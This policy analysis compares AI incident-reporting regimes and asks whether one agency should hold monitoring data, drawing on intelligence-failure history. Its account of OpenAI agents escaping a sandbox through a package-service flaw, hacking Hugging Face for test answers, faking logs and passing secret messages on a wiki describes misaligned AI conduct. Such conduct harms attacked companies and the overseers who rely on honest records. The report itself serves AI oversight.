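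The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) summarises two of the rules that make reporting compulsory. A generative AI provider that discovers illegal content or misuse must stop it, correct the problem and inform "the competent authorities". The provider of a deepfake service must report illegal or harmful content to the Cyberspace Administration and other competent departments. Neither rule specifies which of the other departments should receive a particular report.

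These duties are better suited to controlling content than to monitoring frontier AI. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a model escaping during an internal test, although China's general cybersecurity rules might. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered services, but outsiders can see little of the reports it receives or the information it passes to the ministries.

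### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers to send two kinds of monitoring data to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within fifteen days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months.

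Companies and members of the public file reports through a portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* places under the state's cybersecurity centre. The attorney general receives reports from developers' employees and is the only official who can sue over violations, which carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions.

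The emergency office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 does not extend this permission to the summaries about internal use, which the emergency office must restrict to staff with a specific need to see them. Arnold and Llerena find such limits in state laws confusing, because assessments of internal use are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, and a state emergency office can do little about national security threats by itself.

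New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one occurred. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other agencies, including the attorney general. The office can also make rules requiring more information after an incident. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power, and incident reports under the law need little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies.

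Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Most of the law takes effect on the same day as New York's. The emergency agency administers it in consultation with the attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). Independent audits become compulsory in 2028 (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), and developers will have to send a redacted copy of each report to both offices.

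The California and New York laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so developers apparently would not have to report incidents involving most of the Claude models released in 2026, however serious. California encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily. Its Department of Technology could recommend a better definition of the models covered in its first review, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

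Both states also allow federal rules to replace some of their own. In California, the emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then satisfies state law, even if it reports only to the federal government, but violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. If California judged it equivalent, the voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October could in principle become binding on developers that chose to follow it. The state might then receive fewer reports.

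The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would override the three states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a milder override. Compliance with federal rules would satisfy equivalent or weaker state rules, but states could still require more.

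| Government | Who receives the data | Is reporting compulsory? | Who else may see it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office for models; national authorities for most high-risk systems | Yes, for serious incidents and information requests | National authorities where appropriate; other countries under confidentiality agreements | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
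| Britain | AI Security Institute | No | Cyber agency and regulators, through working links | Institute has found flaws in leading American models |
| China | Cyberspace Administration; other departments in their fields | Yes, mainly for services offered to the public | The other bodies that issued the rules | Registration since 2023; few public details of incident reports |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, for models above 10²⁶ operations | Attorney general, legislature, governor, state and federal agencies, for incident reports | Office found that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold |
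| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, from January 2027 | Other agencies, including the attorney general | Not yet in force |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yes, from January 2027 | Police or safety agencies in an emergency | Not yet in force; audits start in 2028 |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a test environment whose only internet connection was a service that fetched software packages. The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face because they had reasoned that it might store the test answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped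 Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July and said it had learned of the problem only after the announcement, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*.

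California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm. These are death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or over $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and cost far less than that. The fourth requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation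 "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

According to KQED, OpenAI was exempt because the law excludes evaluations of this kind. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking within a sandbox and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. They think the last condition is the hardest to meet, since the damage was limited and fell far short of mass harm. In July it was also unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone. Mission Local has since reported that METR's investigation found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they did. But a developer would still have to decide that all the conditions applied before it had to send a report, even though that report might help officials find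 out whether they did.

European Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after 16 July, it probably told the Commission within the next five days. But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

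The AI Office later found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this breach but that future incidents may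 not have to be reported. The agents in July also used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship. The Act would probably be harder to apply to an incident involving only unreleased models.

None of the other arrangements would have guaranteed a report from OpenAI. The New York and Illinois laws were not in force, and Arnold and Llerena found that both laws define a critical safety incident the same way California's does. Britain's AISI had no power to demand a report. China's 2023 measures would not have covered a comparable internal test by a Chinese developer. Data protection law in Britain and the EU could have required Hugging Face to report any breach of personal data, but a victim's report would not have explained why OpenAI's agents attacked.

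### Did the gap come from the recipients or the rules?

California and the EU each had one main recipient for this kind of report, so the number of recipients cannot explain why only the EU received one. The EU's code of practice sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, while SB 53 requires a report only if someone died, the damage was enormous or the model deceived its developer. The comparison is not perfect, since OpenAI may have notified the Commission voluntarily, or done so because the AI Office would soon be able to fine it. But Illinois's law names two recipients and uses the same definition of a reportable incident as California's, so neither recipient would have been entitled to a report.

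A second body can still help if it has its own power to investigate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into the breach and sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. OpenAI replied that every major developer faces this problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has tested the allegations. If the figure is right, the state's investigation uncovered much more than SB 53 required OpenAI to disclose.

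A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, whether the law names one recipient or several. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki for two months before outside researchers discovered them. OpenAI eventually filed an incident report with the Commission, whose spokesperson would not say when it arrived, according to TNW. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic went back through more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases of unauthorised access of its own.

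In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a brief on these weaknesses, Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. None of its seven recommendations would change the number of agencies that receive reports. The first two, which are the most relevant to California, are that developers should have to report near misses and that the rules should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Goryachev reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state on 22 August to extend the law to training and evaluation.

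Near misses are difficult to define, and a broad duty to report them could produce more reports than officials can read. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) acknowledges that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed by July 2025. Arnold and Llerena would ask for reports of anything likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected hacking skills in a model or a security failure. To limit the burden, they suggest a brief initial notice followed by details, and periodic or aggregated reports for less urgent events.

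Kara also recommends that developers make it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source, which might have spared Hugging Face days of uncertainty about its attacker. Kara would require developers to preserve specified data so that investigators can reconstruct what happened, and would pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. The California lawsuit uses OpenAI's own count of incidents, which suggests why a company might want that protection.

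The remaining two recommendations would require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and plans to fix the failures. Someone would also check that developers carry out the fixes and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The EU does not require an independent investigation, and OpenAI set the terms of the one into the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reports that the company limited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and corrected its security failures. An official investigator could refuse such conditions, but would need legal access to the developer's records and enough technical staff to understand them. SB 53 does not give California's emergency office that access,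 and 36 people may be too few for the AI Office to understand the records.

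## What does a government gain by putting the data in one place?

The main benefit of a single body is that its analysts could compare every report. It could also bring scarce specialists together, spare developers from reporting the same event several times, and make clear who was responsible for spotting a problem. One secure store may be easier to protect than several. American experience with terrorism and cyberattacks suggests that comparing reports helps, but that separate agencies can do much of this by sharing them. It also suggests that an organisation with access to all the reports can still miss the pattern.

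### Connecting scattered reports

Suppose AI agents at five developers escape from their test environments through the same software flaw. Each developer reports to one of three agencies, chosen at random. An agency with one or two reports treats them as isolated accidents and raises the alarm only when it has three.

Each report can go to any of the three agencies, so there are 3⁵ = 243 equally likely ways to distribute the five.

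| How the five reports divide | Number of ways | Does any agency hold three? |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 4, 1, 0 | 30 | Yes |
| 3, 2, 0 | 60 | Yes |
| 3, 1, 1 | 60 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 1 | 90 | No |

Some agency raises the alarm in 153 of the 243 cases, or about 63%. In the other 90, no agency does, even though the government has five reports. One body that received all five reports would raise the alarm in every case.

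The split also delays action. A single recipient would act at the third incident, but with three recipients there is only a one in nine chance that any of them has all three reports by then. If the incidents continue, a recipient would act after about five on average, and after seven at the latest.

Routine sharing removes the gap. If each agency copies its reports to the other two, all three see every report and act at the third incident, just as a single recipient would. Partial sharing can also be enough. If only one of the five reports is copied to all three agencies, at least one agency must also receive two of the other four, giving it three. If two agencies pool their reports, either that pair or the third agency must have at least three. These results depend on the small numbers in the example, and partial sharing may still delay the alarm, but a government could get much of the benefit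 without putting all the data in one place.

In practice, agencies specialise, so reports do not reach them at random. Specialisation can narrow the gap if similar incidents tend to reach the same agency, but it can also widen the gap, because developers have to classify an incident by what happened, often before they know why. Under the federal guidance of October 2026, a developer could report one incident to CISA and another caused by the same flaw to CAISI and the NSA, depending on how much damage the agent did in each.

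The case for combining data is stronger for training runs, because officials may need to add up computing power used at different companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that cloud companies check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power and report high-risk ones to the government. A developer could try to stay below the threshold for these checks by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. If those companies reported to different agencies, nobody would see the total until the agencies combined their figures. Egan and Heim expect cloud companies to need to cooperate with each other and with government to limit evasion. They propose building the staff to run the scheme within the Commerce Department.

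Records of computing power also reveal less than much of the other data developers hold. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, think cloud companies can probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell whether a large job is a training run and how much computing power it used. A government could therefore centralise these records while leaving more sensitive material, such as the results of weapons-related tests, with specialists.

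The example of the five escapes assumes, generously, that an agency with three reports always notices the pattern. If a single recipient's analysts notice it only half the time, they catch 50% of cases. Three separate agencies would catch 63%, even without sharing, if their analysts always noticed the pattern once one agency had three reports.

### From September 11 to Flight 253

The best-known attempt to bring scattered information together followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan inquiry, reported in July 2004 that American agencies had held several clues without combining them. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but neither was on a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight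 schools. The next month, FBI agents in Minneapolis arrested a suspicious flight student without knowing about that warning, even though it came from within their own agency.

The Commission also found that the intelligence agencies were so loosely connected that it was unclear who was in charge overall. It recommended a national intelligence director and a national centre for counterterrorism. Congress largely agreed, and the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 created the director's post and made the new National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) the government's primary organisation for analysing and integrating intelligence on terrorism. The CIA, FBI and NSA kept their own data and analysts, so the NCTC was closer to a lead agency with unusually wide access than to a single body holding all the data.

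Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued that the 9/11 Commission's evidence did not support its remedy. In *The 9/11 Report: A Dissent*, a 2004 review for The New York Times, he gave three other reasons why the agencies had not combined the clues. There was too much information for any one database or network of databases, wide sharing would expose secrets to spies inside the agencies, and agencies hoard information because it gives them power. He expected centralisation to slow the analysis that reached the president and to reduce competition between agencies, so officials would consider fewer threats and fewer interpretations of ambiguous evidence. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he added that such attacks are very hard to foresee, so a successful one does not prove the agencies were badly organised.

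Posner's conclusion about hoarding seems wrong, since a director who can order agencies to release data might reduce hoarding. His point about volume has held up better, partly because of events five years after the reform.

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to set off a concealed bomb on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit. The bomb did not fully detonate, and passengers subdued him. His father had already reported his concerns to American officials in Nigeria, and embassy staff had recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. Intelligence agencies held other reports, some of which only partly identified him.

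The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen failures and concludes that the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) had both the responsibility and the capability to connect the main reports. The NCTC had created a basic record for the attacker, Abdulmutallab, but did not look for more information about him, because its practice was to process what other agencies sent. It had too few analysts, and they were concentrating on possible attacks in Yemen by al-Qaeda's branch there. Nobody had assigned them to follow every sign of a threat to the United States.

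Two of the committee's members, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, added that the CIA and the NCTC both had access to all the relevant reports. The NCTC was the only intelligence agency that could see every intelligence database as well as law enforcement information. But its analysts had to search many of the databases separately and rely on memory to link what they found.

Lack of access caused some of the fourteen failures. The CIA did not circulate one key report until after the attack, and a misconfigured computer profile prevented an FBI analyst from seeing reports in the bureau's own systems. The committee thought either problem might have deprived someone of the chance to make the connection. Wider sharing could therefore have helped, even though two organisations with full access had missed the plot.

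Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that agencies had failed to share intelligence in 2001, but that this time they had shared it and failed to connect and understand it. Chambliss and Burr thought the two cases were more alike than Blair suggested, because some of the same errors preceded both.

Blair also commissioned a review by four current and former officials, the Intelligence Community Review Panel. Its *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) rejects the popular image of "connecting the dots" because the clues about Abdulmutallab lay among thousands of messages a day. The panel thought analysts could still have found the connections. It recommended software that would tolerate misspellings, search several databases at once and alert analysts when a new message matched an old one. The original checks had missed Abdulmutallab's valid US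 visa because one letter was missing from his name.

A single plot is limited evidence. The Senate committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, and the panel pointed out that counterterrorism officers had notable successes in 2009. Neither inquiry measured how many of those successes depended on the NCTC's wide access. But the case shows that access is not enough. An AI agency that received every near-miss report could fail in the same way if nobody had the job of comparing them. Language models can now read and match far more documents than the analysts of 2009 could, which weakens Posner's objection about volume. Officials would still have to decide which matches deserved attention.

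### Making someone answerable

President Obama took responsibility for the failure to stop Abdulmutallab, saying "ultimately the buck stops with me". But The Washington Times (2010) reported that he and his team repeatedly blamed the system rather than any individual. The NCTC similarly told the Senate committee that no organisation was solely responsible for connecting the clues or solely accountable for failing to do so.

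Chambliss and Burr thought this misread the 2004 law. They accepted that having several agencies do the same analysis could catch oversights, but they wanted one agency to have ultimate responsibility. Although Congress had given the NCTC that role five years earlier, the NCTC had not organised itself to perform it. Naming a body in law therefore does little unless its managers also assign the task to particular people.

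The review panel found a similar problem with watchlists. Several agencies handled each nomination, and officials at every step assumed that someone else had done the detailed research. The panel wanted one organisation to be solely responsible for tracking and warning about threats that could reach the United States, and thought the NCTC was the natural choice. It also supported the NCTC's plan for a "pursuit group" to follow up fragmentary leads.

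These are good reasons to make one office responsible for analysis, but that office does not need to hold all the data. A law could require it to compare every report of an AI control incident and to answer to the legislature if it missed a pattern, while CISA, CAISI and the NSA kept the reports they already receive. No federal office has that duty. A single body holding all the data would also make the same officials answerable for gaps in collection, which matters if an agency fails to ask for the right information.

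Clear responsibility can also lead officials to issue too many warnings, since they have little reason to hold back if they expect blame for a missed threat. After the Christmas attack, nominations to the watchlists rose so sharply that the review panel worried the warnings would become noise.

### Pooling scarce specialists

Governments have few people who can judge evidence about frontier AI, and even CAISI and the EU's AI Office have small teams. If three agencies each built a team to read the same reports, they would compete with one another and with the developers for the same recruits.

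The NCTC and the CIA's Counterterrorism Center had this problem. They drew mainly on the same pool of analysts, and the Intelligence Community Review Panel thought their rivalry wasted energy and made weak signals harder to find. The officers it interviewed generally denied that rivalry had contributed directly to the failure, and the panel could not settle the point. It considered merging the two organisations' analysis but decided that the differences in their legal powers and access to data were too important. Instead, it recommended dividing the work more clearly and exchanging staff regularly.

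*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggests a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably at NIST, that would not take over other agencies' work. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report failures, security breaches and dangerous capabilities. Staff would follow up credible reports, look for patterns and alert other departments. The hub would also develop a common classification of incidents to make reports from different sources easier to compare.

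Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost between $10 million and $25 million a year. CAISI's entire budget of about $15 million falls within that range, so it could not run the hub on top of its existing duties without more money. Three agencies that each built a full version would together spend between $30 million and $75 million a year, although they would presumably share some of the work.

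The hub could not employ every kind of expert it needed. Croxton and colleagues prefer NIST to CISA partly because they doubt that CISA has the expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But NIST would also need help with those threats, and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories already employ many of the specialists. Pooling works best for experts on general model behavior, because every agency needs them. Experts on pathogens or nuclear weapons may be more useful where they already work, as long as the hub can consult them quickly.

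A central body may still lack the staff it needs when something goes wrong. Before the attempted Christmas Day bombing in 2009, the US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) was due to lose about 35 posts, even though its role was set out in law.

### Reporting once

When many agencies write reporting rules separately, the requirements can multiply, as they have in cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set up a council to review the federal requirements. The council found 45 active requirements at 22 agencies and expected another seven, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). The law firm Wiley's summary, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), gives the combined total of 52 requirements in effect or proposed.

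No company has to meet all 52 requirements, because many apply only to particular industries. But a company subject to several may have to report the same attack in different terms and by different deadlines while still trying to stop the damage. *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023) notes that some of the requirements conflict. The review, which drew on the leaders of 33 departments and agencies, proposed common definitions and procedures.

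The law that ordered the review, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), also made CISA the main recipient of incident reports. It will require many companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The FBI made a late attempt to become a second official recipient, but lawmakers resisted, according to *Deputy cyber director Walden says 'backend' incident reporting issues are being worked* (Mitchell, 2022). Kemba Walden, a senior White House cyber official, nevertheless told companies they could contact either agency and leave the government to work out who else needed the information.

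Under CIRCIA, a federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours, and CISA must share reports with other appropriate agencies. A company that already reports to another agency need not send a second report to CISA if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Each company could therefore report once, even if different companies reported to different agencies.

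More than four years after Congress passed the law, companies still don't have to report under it. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated it would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The government's audit office reported that Homeland Security planned to finish the rule by October 2025 (GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*). CISA missed that date and a later target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

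Part of the delay comes from overlap between reporting requirements, which CIRCIA was supposed to reduce. Companies objected that the proposed rule was too broad, cost too much and overlapped with existing requirements. Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule into those requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). The older rules generally remain in force, so CIRCIA may require some companies to file an additional report until agencies sign sharing agreements.

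AI has not reached this point. American developers have a handful of bodies to report incidents to, and federal reporting is mostly voluntary, although state laws already set different deadlines. Congress could choose a main recipient now, before more agencies write their own rules, and avoid the long negotiation that CISA has faced. If it waits, the body it chooses will have to replace the existing recipients or be added to them.

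A common form would save developers much of the work even if several agencies received it, and it would also help analysts. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form for cyber incidents that describes attackers' methods in standard terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue. According to MeriTalk, CISA expects the new terms to help it find links between incidents that might otherwise look unrelated. AI agencies could agree on similar terms for how an agent escaped, which controls failed and what the agent did next. Without shared terms, even a single body might receive several reports that describe the same flaw differently.

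### Protecting one store

One secure store needs only one set of buildings, staff checks and computer defences, so a government can afford better ones. How much this helps depends on whether the data would otherwise be copied to several places or split between them.

Suppose each data store has an independent 5% chance of a theft in any year, and a thief takes everything in it. If three agencies each hold a complete copy, the chance that at least one thief gets all the data is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single store. If each agency holds a different third, the chance of at least one theft is still about 14%, but each theft exposes only a third of the data, so the average loss is the same as with a single store. Holding the data in one body is therefore clearly safer than keeping three full copies, but it lowers the average loss compared with three separate parts only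 if that body is better defended. It might be better defended, especially if the smaller agencies have weak security, but a complete collection would also attract more determined thieves.

This complicates the routine sharing that closed the gap in the five-escapes example. Agencies that copy every report to each other can all see the pattern, but they create more places from which someone can steal the reports. The review panel's long-term plan for counterterrorism suggests a compromise. Agencies would label each piece of data with the permission needed to read it, use one system to identify staff, and let analysts search from a single screen every database they were allowed to see. AI agencies could search one another's reports this way without each keeping a full copy, though a thief who took over a senior analyst's account could search them too.

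## What does a government risk by relying on one body?

If only one body receives monitoring data, nobody else in government has the evidence to correct its mistakes. Anyone who wants to silence or lobby the monitors, or steal their data, also has only one organisation to target. A second body reduces these risks only to the extent that it would not fail for the same reasons as the first, and agencies of the same government tend to have a lot in common.

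### Missed warnings

The classic defence of overlapping agencies is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau. Landau describes an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. He argues that airliners are reliable because they have so much redundancy, meaning several parts that can do the same job, and that public bodies need redundancy too. He warns that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

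Suppose one body misses 20% of the serious warnings in its data. If a second body is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, both will miss the same warning 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A third such body would reduce that to 0.8%.

These figures hold only if failures are independent. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over Indonesia. Boeing gave the 747 four engines partly so that it could keep flying if some failed, but volcanic ash had clogged them all, and they restarted only after the plane had dropped out of the ash. This was a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once because they share a weakness.

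Now suppose half of each body's misses have a shared cause, such as a developer's report that leaves out the crucial fact. Both bodies then miss the same 10% of warnings. Each independently misses another 10%, which is about 11% of the remaining warnings, so both miss a further 0.9 × 0.11², or about 1%. In total, about 11% of warnings escape both bodies, nearly three times the 4% that would escape two fully independent bodies.

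| Number of bodies | All miss the warning, if errors are independent | All miss it, if half of each body's misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

A second body still nearly halves the misses, but adding more barely reduces them further. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, gives the general rule that no amount of redundancy can make total failure less likely than a common-cause failure.

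For frontier AI, the most obvious shared cause is the developer. Three agencies that read the same incident report will all miss whatever the developer left out or failed to notice. An agency that runs its own tests on the model, or hears from the victim of an attack, has a better chance of finding the missing information. For example, Hugging Face announced the July 2026 breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

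But one body could also run tests and take reports from victims, and these varied sources would give it much of the benefit that Landau attributes to separate organisations. It could less easily get a second set of managers with different assumptions about which reports deserve attention.

### Shirking and false alarms

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that this could make the sites less secure. Each new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards might also relax because they expect colleagues to do the work, and managers who feel well protected might take more risks. Extra safeguards can also cause accidents. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes a nuclear reactor in which an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow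 of coolant.

Agencies that share a task can shirk it, as the watchlist errors before the attempted bombing of Flight 253 showed. The damage depends on how quickly each agency's effort falls as others are added. In Sagan's model, as set out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, four are barely better than one, and six are useless. If one monitoring body catches 80% of warnings and effectiveness falls at the same rate, two or three bodies miss about 12%, four miss 18% and five miss 33%. Even on this pessimistic assumption, adding a second body reduces the share of warnings missed, although five bodies together miss more than the 20% that one would miss alone.

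Bunn replies that the collapse comes from how Sagan does the subtraction. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force becomes about 92% effective at five guards and declines only slowly after that. Extra guards can also make each other more reliable, since a larger force can require two of them to be present for any critical task. Nobody had public data to show which curve was right. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) presents a computer simulation that supported two of Sagan's three concerns, but a simulation also depends on its assumptions.

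Bunn's solution was to measure the effect in exercises, where mock attackers with harmless weapons try to break into real nuclear sites. A government could test AI monitoring in a similar way by slipping invented incident reports into the agencies' normal intake. The results would show how many each agency missed and whether different agencies missed the same ones.

Adding more bodies also produces more false alarms. Suppose each body independently and wrongly flags 5% of harmless reports. If ministers act whenever either of two bodies warns them, they will act on 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, of harmless reports. If ten of 1,000 reports describe a real danger, ministers will act on about 97 false alarms instead of 50. They could wait until both bodies agree, but they would then miss more real dangers than they would with one body.

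| When ministers act | Real dangers they miss | Harmless reports they act on | False alarms among 990 harmless reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body warns them | 20% | 5% | 50 |
| Either of two bodies warns them | 4% | 9.8% | 97 |
| Both of two bodies warn them | 36% | 0.3% | 2 |
| At least two of three bodies warn them | 10.4% | 0.7% | 7 |

Under the two-out-of-three rule, ministers would miss fewer dangers and act on fewer harmless reports than if they relied on a single body. This would hold even if half of each body's errors had shared causes, in which case ministers would miss about 13% of dangers and act on about 3% of harmless reports. But the rule needs three competent teams, which would be hard to staff when even CAISI and the EU's AI Office have so few people. It also delays action until a second team has finished its work, and an escaped AI agent can do a lot of damage in that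 time.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

Several teams of American intelligence analysts worked on Iraq in 2002. In a National Intelligence Estimate completed that October, they jointly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most agencies judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

The nuclear judgement relied partly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) record that most agencies thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's technical experts considered them poorly suited to that purpose. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. It also found no compelling case that Iraq had a coherent nuclear weapons programme, and called the claims that Iraq had sought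 uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

According to a note in the collection of declassified documents that includes the US Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), the department disagreed about the tubes but accepted the prevailing view that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The department had the best technical knowledge of any agency, yet it kept that conclusion after rejecting an important piece of the evidence for it.

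The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the product of an official inquiry, found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed poor intelligence collection, serious errors of analysis and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis was assumption. It found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence.

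State's dissent is good evidence for Landau's argument, because a separate group of analysts saw what the majority had missed. The rest of the estimate supports the warning about shared causes. The key judgements contain no dissent on whether Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, although the Air Force's intelligence director disputed the purpose of Iraq's drones. All the agencies had little information about Iraq after inspectors left in 1998, and more analysts could not make up for that.

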